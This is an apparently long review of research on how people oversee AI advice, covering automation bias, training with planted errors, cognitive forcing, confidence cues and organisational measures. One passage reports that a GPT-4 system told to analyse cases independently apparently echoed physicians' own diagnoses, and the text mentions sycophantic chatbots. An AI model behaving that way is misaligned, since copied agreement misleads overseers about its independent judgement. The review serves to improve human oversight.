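The trial shows that flawed advice can still lower physicians' scores after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. The course may have prevented almost half of the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but it made no difference if they would have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then give half of each group flawed advice.

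The 14 points also combine the effect of automation bias with that of losing good advice, because one group had good advice on all six cases and the other had it on only three. A physician who rejected every wrong recommendation would still have lost the help that the other group received on those cases. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, separating the two effects would require a group that worked without AI. The 14 points are also an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

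### What changed in each study

In the table, "no clear change" means any difference was too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, and a dash means there is no usable result.

| Study | Teaching | Knowledge | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Training about automation bias | – | Fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors | – | – |
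| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text | Higher self-ratings on two of three topics | No clear change | Rose | Possibly worse |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | One sentence giving the error rate | – | Fell late in the task, compared with no figure | No clear change | Probably better |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | General warning | More people noticed errors (93% compared with 82%) | Fell | No clear change | Better |
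| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | General warning | No clear change | No clear change with the AI on | No clear change | No clear change |
| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to be sceptical | – | No clear change | Slightly less benefit from right advice | No better |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | – | – | – | Better at judging answers, but possibly just more suspicious |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Video lesson on sycophancy | – | – | – | Final rankings no more accurate |
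| Leffrang and colleagues | None; compared people by existing literacy | – | Lower with higher literacy | Probably higher with higher literacy | Probably better with higher literacy |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Overview of prompting | – | Probably rose | – | – |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course for everyone | – | Remained, but no untrained group for comparison | – | – |

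## Practice with errors and debiasing exercises

In practice training, people encounter an AI's mistakes first-hand where nobody gets hurt, rather than just being told about them in a warning or an AI literacy course. For example, a benefits office could give a trainee 40 closed cases, each with an AI recommendation, and make some of the recommendations wrong. The trainee reads each file and recommendation and commits to a decision. Before the next case, he learns whether he was right and what in the file should have alerted him to any error in the recommendation.

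Committing to a decision matters because people who see the answer first can easily believe they would have spotted the error. Feedback during practice matters because they may get none on live cases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, note that training can work very well in fields such as weather forecasting and firefighting, where experts learn to recognise patterns, and that expertise seems to depend partly on clear feedback.

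Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, offer a reason why experience might succeed where a lecture fails. Each time an automated aid is right, its user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so she skips more of them. A lecture has to counteract this daily experience, in which almost every check proves unnecessary. When the aid fails, she trusts it less and checks it more, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have much more effect than one success.

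### A decision aid that fails during training

Manzey's group in Berlin tested this idea with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and suggests what to do. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking to see readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks show what the operator looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

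In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of an automated diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

The evidence that the training also made participants less likely to follow wrong advice is much weaker. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants, about 21% of the total, followed it. They had generally checked less than those who caught the error, so more checking ought to help. But five errors split between two groups are too few to show whether the training prevented any.

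### Missed alarms

In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same simulation to study a different failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They told all 23 participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for half of the participants. These participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. For the other half, the aid caught all ten. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

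| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Practice reduced omission errors, which is encouraging because the training by Skitka and colleagues had not. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference at the first missed alarm was statistically significant.

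By the second missed alarm, people who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had practised, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. This evidence suggests that the main benefit of practice is that the first failure happens in training, which matters a lot if the first failure in live work could be a missed tumour.

Practice with missed alarms did not make people less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of participants followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look harder for faults when the aid raised no alarm. People were partly right not to generalize, since an unreliable alarm is little reason to doubt a diagnosis. But this means trainers have to include every kind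 of failure they want people to catch.

### What one early failure changes

Manzey and colleagues then tested how long the effect of a failure lasts with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It was then right five or twenty times in a row before giving another wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that all the students had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. The experiment therefore compares a warning alone with a warning plus one real failure.

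| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is better evidence that encountering a failure makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Only 11 people made the error, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a twentyfold reduction.

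The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as it kept giving correct diagnoses. The recovery in trust did not bring a matching decline in checking. Over the longer sessions, these students looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not experienced a failure. So an organisation doesn't have to make its overseers permanently distrustful to keep them checking.

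Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three, for instance, said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Rewarding trainees for opening the right screens would not catch this error, so trainees should also have to state what each reading implies about the AI's answer.

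The spacecraft task suited this kind of training because the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An official using a risk score often has no comparable evidence to check it against. Checking can also take a lot of work. In another experiment in the same paper, people checked simple faults almost completely but complex ones less thoroughly, because they could confirm those only by intervening in the system. The researchers recorded how often people followed wrong diagnoses but not how often they rejected right ones.

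The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is less hopeful than the results of his experiments, but the two can be reconciled because the experiments found that training reduced the bias without eliminating it. Practice with an aid that always works may even lead people to check less, by teaching them that checking is a waste of time.

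### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Trainers also have to decide which errors to show. Modern AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Errors on easy tasks might reduce people's confidence more than errors on hard tasks. In earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, people judged a model less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy.

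Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether such errors also change what people do. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

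People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing trainees an AI's most absurd mistakes may therefore have little more effect on how much they use it than showing them ordinary mistakes.

Participants bid less for the tool when it made more errors. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. This small adjustment was partly reasonable, because ten examples are few and success also depended on the instructions participants wrote themselves.

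The bids measure general willingness to use the tool. They don't show whether people who had seen it fail on easy diagrams became warier of easy diagrams in particular, which is what an overseer would need to learn. Practice sets with far more errors than the real system makes could also teach people to reject the system's output too often. Trainers can guard against this by telling people the real error rate.

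### Games and videos against bias

Training can also target general biases without involving an AI. Morewedge and colleagues tested such training in two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency. Participants either watched a video for about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers), and explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second covered judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring.

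The videos explained each bias, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. The games taught similar remedies but first led players to show the biases by having them make decisions on limited evidence. At the end of each level, players learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

The researchers measured bias before the training, immediately afterwards and 8 or 12 weeks later. Medical Xpress' *Video games can improve decision-making* (2016) gives the results of the second experiment, which included anchoring.

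| Reduction in bias | Immediately | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 25% | 19% |

Both kinds of training had lost about a quarter of their effect by the follow-up, so practice and feedback seem to have made the effect larger but not longer-lasting. The game also took about twice as long as the video, so the extra time may explain some of its advantage. Even so, an effect that lasts for weeks after a single session is much better than the results of most earlier attempts.

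### A test that students did not recognise

People may avoid a bias on a questionnaire because they realise what it is testing, but still fall for it in ordinary work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested the game's effects in a setting that did not remind students of it. Business students in Paris played the game on confirmation bias for 80 to 100 minutes. One of their regular courses also set them an unannounced case about a car-racing team, which some students did before playing the game and others after.

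The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a launch in cold weather. A racing team must either race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story makes racing look like the better choice. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive by itself. Another shows the races without failures. Students must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

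The analysis covered 290 students. Most students in both groups made the worse choice, which was to race, but the share was lower among trained students (58.8%) than untrained students (72.2%). According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but these shares imply a fall of about 19%. The students' written reasons suggest that the training worked by making their search for support less one-sided.

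Students picked their own training sessions instead of being assigned at random, and those who trained before the case scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. That difference could explain the effect, but two checks make this less likely. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, grades and other differences. It was also at least as large among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not.

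According to PsyPost, the results address the worry that debiasing training makes people overcorrect, because trained students were more likely to choose the best option. But one case can't settle this, since withdrawing from the race was the right answer and a student who had only become more cautious would also have done better. The training did lower students' confidence in their decisions. A second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would show whether students had learned to weigh the evidence or had just become more cautious.

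### Seeing bias mainly in others

These results contrast with much other evidence that people who know about errors in reasoning still make them. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent as other academics when judging similar moral dilemmas. In another study they cite, physicians, like patients, chose differently when researchers described treatments by death rates instead of survival rates.

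The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, may help to explain why knowing about a bias is not enough. An overseer can take a course on automation bias, agree that the problem is serious, and conclude that her colleagues should check more carefully. She can still believe that she already does, because the course gives her no evidence about her own checking. A record of the six wrong suggestions she accepted that morning is harder to dismiss because it shows her own errors.

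The game gives players that kind of record. Among the 225 students who completed a questionnaire on the blind spot after the racing case, those who had played the game scored lower (0.88) than those who hadn't (1.27). But the game had also taught players what the blind spot is, so some may have known which answers would look good. The racing case is stronger evidence because the students did not know that it tested for bias.

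None of these students had advice from an AI. Someone who learns to look for evidence against her own hypothesis may also look for evidence against an AI's, but she may not think to do so when the AI has already given her an answer.

### Inoculation

In psychology, inoculation means protecting people against persuasion by exposing them to a weakened form of it in advance. William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People learn that someone may try to mislead them, then practise refuting a weak example to prepare for stronger ones.

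Inoculating overseers would mean showing them misleading AI output with a fault they can find. For example, a trainer might give a contract reviewer a confident AI answer that quotes a real clause but draws a conclusion the clause doesn't support. The trainer would tell her beforehand that the quotation is accurate but the reasoning is wrong, and ask her to find the flaw. This would teach her how a certain kind of wrong answer persuades people, while ordinary practice with errors teaches her that the AI can be wrong.

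The closest experiments with AI each leave out part of this procedure, so they can't show whether it works. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned writers about a biased autocomplete, without success, but did not have them practise refuting its suggestions. Puppart and Aru showed pupils screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, but the pupils only read about them. The Berlin trainees saw full-strength failures instead of weakened ones. A proper trial would give some overseers the exercise and others ordinary practice, then test both groups on correct answers, misleading answers of the kind used in the exercise and misleading answers of a new kind.

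### New systems and outdated errors

The Berlin experiments trained and tested people on the same aid, so they can't show whether the benefit would carry over to another system. It didn't carry over from alarms to diagnoses even within one aid, which is a bad sign. Sellier's results are more encouraging, because the students applied what they learned from a game about corporate fraud to car racing. Perhaps a general habit, such as asking what would show that an answer is wrong, transfers better than knowledge of one system's faults.

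It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. The Berlin students worked with the aid for two hours at most. In the racing case, 57% of students who had trained up to 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. The later group had only 57 students, so the difference may be due to chance, or the effect may have largely faded. An overseer may see thousands of correct outputs in a year, and each one makes checking feel less necessary, so she would probably need refresher sessions or known errors planted among her live cases.

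Developers also replace models often, and a new model may no longer make the errors that people trained on. Suppose an AI legal assistant makes 100 errors per 1,000 answers, 60 of them invented references. Training raises the share of invented references that reviewers catch from 50% to 90%, so they catch 24 more errors. If the next version makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers, two of them invented references, the same training helps reviewers catch less than one more. If the time they spend checking references also lowers the share of other errors they catch from 50% to 40%, they miss about two more of those, and the training leaves them catching about one fewer error overall.

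A training department can limit this problem by drawing its practice cases from the current system's recent mistakes and replacing them when the system changes. This requires someone to keep finding those mistakes, and the cases will still leave out the errors nobody has caught, which are the ones reviewers most need to practise on.

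## Changing how each decision is made

An organisation can also change how its overseers decide each case instead of training them. For example, a hospital could hide the AI's answer from a radiologist until she has written down her own. This rule doesn't depend on her remembering a course, and it still applies when the developer replaces the model and the old model's errors disappear.

The best-known remedy of this kind is cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The physician Pat Croskerry described the idea for medicine in 2003. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, including checklists, pauses called diagnostic time-outs, and a rule that doctors must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

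### Three ways to hold back the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing, meaning steps taken at the moment of decision, with people using AI advice. They cite clinical research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

An overseer who records her own answer first then sees the AI's suggestion and keeps or changes her answer. If the system delays its suggestion, she sees the case at once but waits for the suggestion (30 seconds in this experiment). The researchers hoped that people would form a view while they waited, but the design doesn't require them to. If the system answers only on request, she clicks a button to see the suggestion, and may pay more attention to an explanation she has asked for.

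| Step | Problem it targets | Problem it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own answer first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Anchoring on one's own answer |
| Delaying the AI's answer | Accepting a suggestion without thinking | Confirmation bias, if she reads the AI's explanation only for support for her view |
| Showing the answer on request | Resistance to unwanted advice | Overconfidence, because she won't ask when she feels sure |

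Letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer is probably the weakest protection. The puzzle solvers studied by Shaw and Nave saw it only if they asked, and they still followed most of the AI's wrong answers.

### Replacing carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

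Each participant used two of several designs. Some designs included one of the three forcing steps, others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one gave no AI advice. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate based on the first two rows and the fact that the AI was right in three quarters of the meals.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
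|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | – | 72% | 67% |

Forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong here. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was about 8 percentage points when they saw the advice immediately, and about 19 points with forcing. Overall accuracy barely changed. It rose by about 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong and fell by about 5 points on the meals it got right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain.

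The improvement disappears if one counts the whole task, including the choice of replacement. By the same calculation, people followed the AI's complete suggestion 46% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. With forcing, the figures were 41% and 26%. The gap stayed at about 15 points, and people had only become less willing to follow it. These estimates are calculated from rounded averages, and the small decreases could be due to chance.

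People without AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so it is unclear which works best.

In the same experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex but liked them only slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale), and neither this difference nor the one in trust was significant. The experiment is nonetheless known for finding that users liked the effective designs least. The main support for this is that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. That correlation could arise even if nobody minded the forcing, because someone who trusts an AI will tend both to rate it highly and to follow its mistakes.

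Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing might mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete decisions that these people got right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. However, the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) at picking the ingredient alone, so the evidence for an unequal benefit is mixed.

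Other researchers have compared judging before seeing the AI's recommendation with judging after. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which people who judged first followed fewer wrong recommendations, while those who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster and more confident. It also cites a study that found no significant difference in accuracy. The meal experiment shows that these results are compatible.

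### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Overseers most need their own judgement when a reliable system starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging first would help physicians cope with such a failure. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, and most of the rest were still in specialist training.

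Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, a further clue that something was wrong.

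Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The others listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording, and gave a final answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Judging first did not help in the last block, where it should have helped most because every recommendation was wrong. Those who judged first rejected 52% of the recommendations, while those who saw the AI first rejected 65%.

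Whether judging first did harm is much less certain. The difference between the groups varied significantly across the blocks, but the gap in the last block was 12.5 points, and given the spread of the scores, the true effect there could be anything from a 2-point advantage for judging first to a 27-point disadvantage.

Participants who judged first did not become less accurate on their own as the experiment went on, but in the last three blocks their final answers were on average less accurate than their first ones. Some participants must therefore have recorded a right answer and then given it up. This is the opposite of the problem De Brito Duarte and Campos warned about, which is that people who judge first may cling to their own answer.

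Giving up one's own answer can be reasonable if the AI has a better record. Suppose that a physician alone is right with probability *h*, that the AI is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the AI are

p(1 − h) / ((1 − p)h).

These odds favour the AI whenever it is more accurate than she is. The table assumes she is right on 80% of the sounds.

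| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in ten sounds | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as announced) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

If she believed the announced figure, she would be right to side with the AI whenever they disagreed. Recording her own answer ensures she has an independent view but gives her no reason to trust that view over a system with a better reputation. She would have a reason only if she noticed that the AI's accuracy had changed.

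A participant who judged first could have noticed from her recorded answers that the AI had become less reliable, because she and the AI would disagree about eight times in the last block instead of about twice. But only three participants in each group mentioned declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, a third of those who had judged first said they had noticed a decline, compared with 42% of the others.

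Some seem to have blamed themselves instead. They became less confident in their first answers before their trust in the AI fell, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt their own judgement when they should have doubted the AI's. This explanation is tentative because the experiment did not vary the figure. The experiment also gave no feedback, so a physician who kept disagreeing with the AI could not tell which of them was wrong. A computer could count each physician's disagreements with the AI and raise an alarm when they became unusually frequent.

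The experiment simulated an extreme failure over 40 sounds, and real systems may fail more slowly or only for some patients. Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging first could also help preserve physicians' diagnostic skills, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a single session.

### The AI as first or second opinion

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) also varied the order of human and AI judgement, in realistic diagnosis. Radiologists saw an AI's findings either at the start of a case or after making a provisional decision. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that radiologists anchor on findings they see at the start.

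In their own trial, Everett and colleagues tested whether physicians should see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with physicians. The 70 participants had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first worked with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after seeing its analysis. The AI also compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis.

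| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than physicians without AI, a baseline taken from the second-opinion group's first answers, before they saw the AI's. The 3-point difference between the two groups was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher than the second-opinion group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, but that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1 to 16 points.

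Anchoring on the AI may have helped the physicians in this trial because the AI was better than they were. With a poor system, anchoring would make them less accurate, so the order that gives the best average scores may not be the best one for catching errors.

The trial doesn't show whether either order helped physicians tell right advice from wrong. The researchers did not plant errors or report separately how often physicians followed right and wrong advice, and scores could have risen simply because physicians adopted more of the AI's answers. In the second-opinion group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (about 8% of the cases), so the analysis sometimes led physicians to abandon better answers.

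Judging first also affected the AI. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it seems to have used them anyway. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's analyses with physicians' unaided answers in a sample of 29 cases from each group. The AI's analysis included all three diagnoses a physician had given for the same case 48% of the time when it had seen those answers, and 3% of the time when it had not.

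A second opinion that copies the first is a poor check on it, for the same reason that a sycophantic chatbot's agreement is weak evidence. In the second-opinion group, 97% of physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated. In principle, the remedy is simple. The software should store the physician's answer, send the AI only the case, and show both answers to each side once both are complete.

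Judging first took little extra time in this trial. It added about 57 seconds to cases that took ten and a half minutes with the AI first, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. But the physicians had to write a full analysis in either order. Where an overseer would otherwise only glance at the AI's answer, judging first means doing the whole task herself, and the organisation loses most of the time it hoped to save.

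### A benchmark score and a traffic light

A different approach is to show the AI's answer immediately, with information about how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this in Pakistan. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. The study follows the team's 2025 trial, in which flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course.

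The 72 physicians in the new trial had also received training in using language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a coloured light.

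The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was also the model under review. The light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The result is promising, but the study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and the lower end of the interval would be a very small benefit.

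The cues may also help more than the average suggests, because physicians saw them only if they opened the panel with ChatGPT's recommendation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in the 2025 trial consulted ChatGPT. If a similar share opened the panel here, the cues could not have affected the other 30% or so.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But scores on the sound cases may also have risen, if a green or orange light persuaded sceptical physicians to accept good advice. A general drop in acceptance is a less likely explanation, because physicians would also have rejected more of the good advice. Separate scores for sound and flawed recommendations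 would show which explanation is right.

The two cues work differently, and the trial tested them only together. The benchmark score, like the error rates in Vicente and Matute's warnings, is the same for every case, so it can't help a physician identify which recommendation is wrong. The researchers meant the score as a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but it may instead make physicians defer too much, as Schlicker and colleagues suspect their 96% figure did. A physician who expected an AI to be right 70% of the time will trust it more when she reads that it scored 90%.

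The light can improve discrimination because it differs between cases. She would then be relying on the models behind it for part of the detection, and she could not do much better than those models unless she also examined the case. Buçinca and colleagues had less success with a simpler signal. One of their designs told people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, but this was not measurably better than showing an explanation alone.

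### When the light is wrong

A confidence signal is itself advice, and an overseer can trust it too much. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a reviewer without any signal catches half of them. She is then given a light that turns red when the AI's confidence is low. She examines the red cases closely and catches 90% of the errors there, but relaxes on the others and catches only 20%. If the light turns red for 70 of the 100 errors, she catches 63 of those and 6 of the rest, or 69 in total. If it turns red for only 30, she catches 27 of those and 14 of the rest, or 41 in total, fewer than the 50 she caught without it. The light has to flag at least 43 of the 100 errors for her to catch more than she would without it.

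The physicians' trial may have made the light look better at this than it would be in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations themselves, and a competent model may easily detect that an altered diagnosis doesn't fit the case. A model's own mistakes are harder to detect. GPT-5.1 is likely to give high confidence to an error it would make itself, and other models trained on similar material may make the same error. Their combined confidence could then be high for the same errors that a physician finds convincing.

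Researchers could measure how much people over-trust the light by showing some physicians a wrong recommendation with a green light beside it and others the same recommendation without the light. If the first group accepted it more often, the light would be a new source of automation bias. The test should use errors that models make in practice, since those determine how often the light will mislead physicians.

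Organisations could also use the AI's confidence to decide when to require more thought. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. This would save time and annoy people less, but they would not be made to take the extra step when the AI was confidently wrong.

For a coding agent, the severity of a possible mistake may be a better guide than the agent's confidence to when the software should ask the developer what he expects. A developer who had to write down his expectations before every command would soon type anything to get past the question. The software could instead ask only before a command that deletes files, and have him name the folder he expects to lose before it shows which one the command would delete. A mismatch would then be hard to overlook.

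## Organising the work of oversight

A rule about how to decide each case may not be enough, because a tired overseer who is asked to enter her own answer can type anything. Her organisation can also change how many cases she gets, when she stops, who checks her work and what her manager rewards.

### A list of measures

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They report no experiments, but they collect possible remedies from research on automation, psychology and interface design. The table lists the main ones that an organisation could adopt.

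| Measure | Failure it targets | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Missing rare errors | Long use in airport screening |
| Tracking override rates and review times | Fatigue and habitual approval | Both can change for harmless reasons |
| Tracking requests for more evidence | Failing to look closer when stakes rise | None; untested proposal |
| Tracking whether the AI's style changes as users tire | Smooth or confident output that discourages checking | None; untested proposal |
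| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue | Mixed |
| Regular unaided work | Lost skill and inattention | A flight-simulation experiment |
| Role separation | A personal interest in approval | A field experiment with pollution auditors |
| Rewards for scrutiny | Pressure to approve quickly | A puzzle experiment that combined money with feedback |

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the two untested ideas themselves. Most of the others come from settings without modern AI, so they are also largely untested for supervising agents.

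Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, role separation, seeded errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment she decides, so they still work when that judgement is failing. But seeded errors and tracking only detect a problem, so somebody then has to give the overseer a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

### How many errors to plant

A seeded error is a known error placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. A benefits office could take a closed claim, attach a wrong AI recommendation and mix it into an official's normal work. If the official accepts the recommendation, the office has direct evidence that the official missed an error, which it rarely gets from live claims.

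Suppose the office wants to know an official's catch rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If his true catch rate is *c*, the office needs about

1.96² × c(1 − c) / 0.1² = 384 × c(1 − c)

planted cases.

| True catch rate | Cases needed to be within 10 points | Cases needed to be within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 |

The office doesn't know the catch rate in advance, so it should plan for 96 planted cases. At one per working day, that takes nearly five months, and the official's catch rate may have changed by then. Detecting a change takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the office needs about 290 planted cases before the fall and 290 after it.

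Ten officials can supply 96 cases in two weeks at the same rate. The pooled result is enough to show whether the team's oversight works, but not to identify a weak reviewer.

An official who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the office should also plant claims whose recommendations it knows are right and count how often officials overturn those recommendations.

### False threats in luggage X-rays

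Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and learns immediately whether the software inserted it. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image, so the test doesn't hide a real threat.

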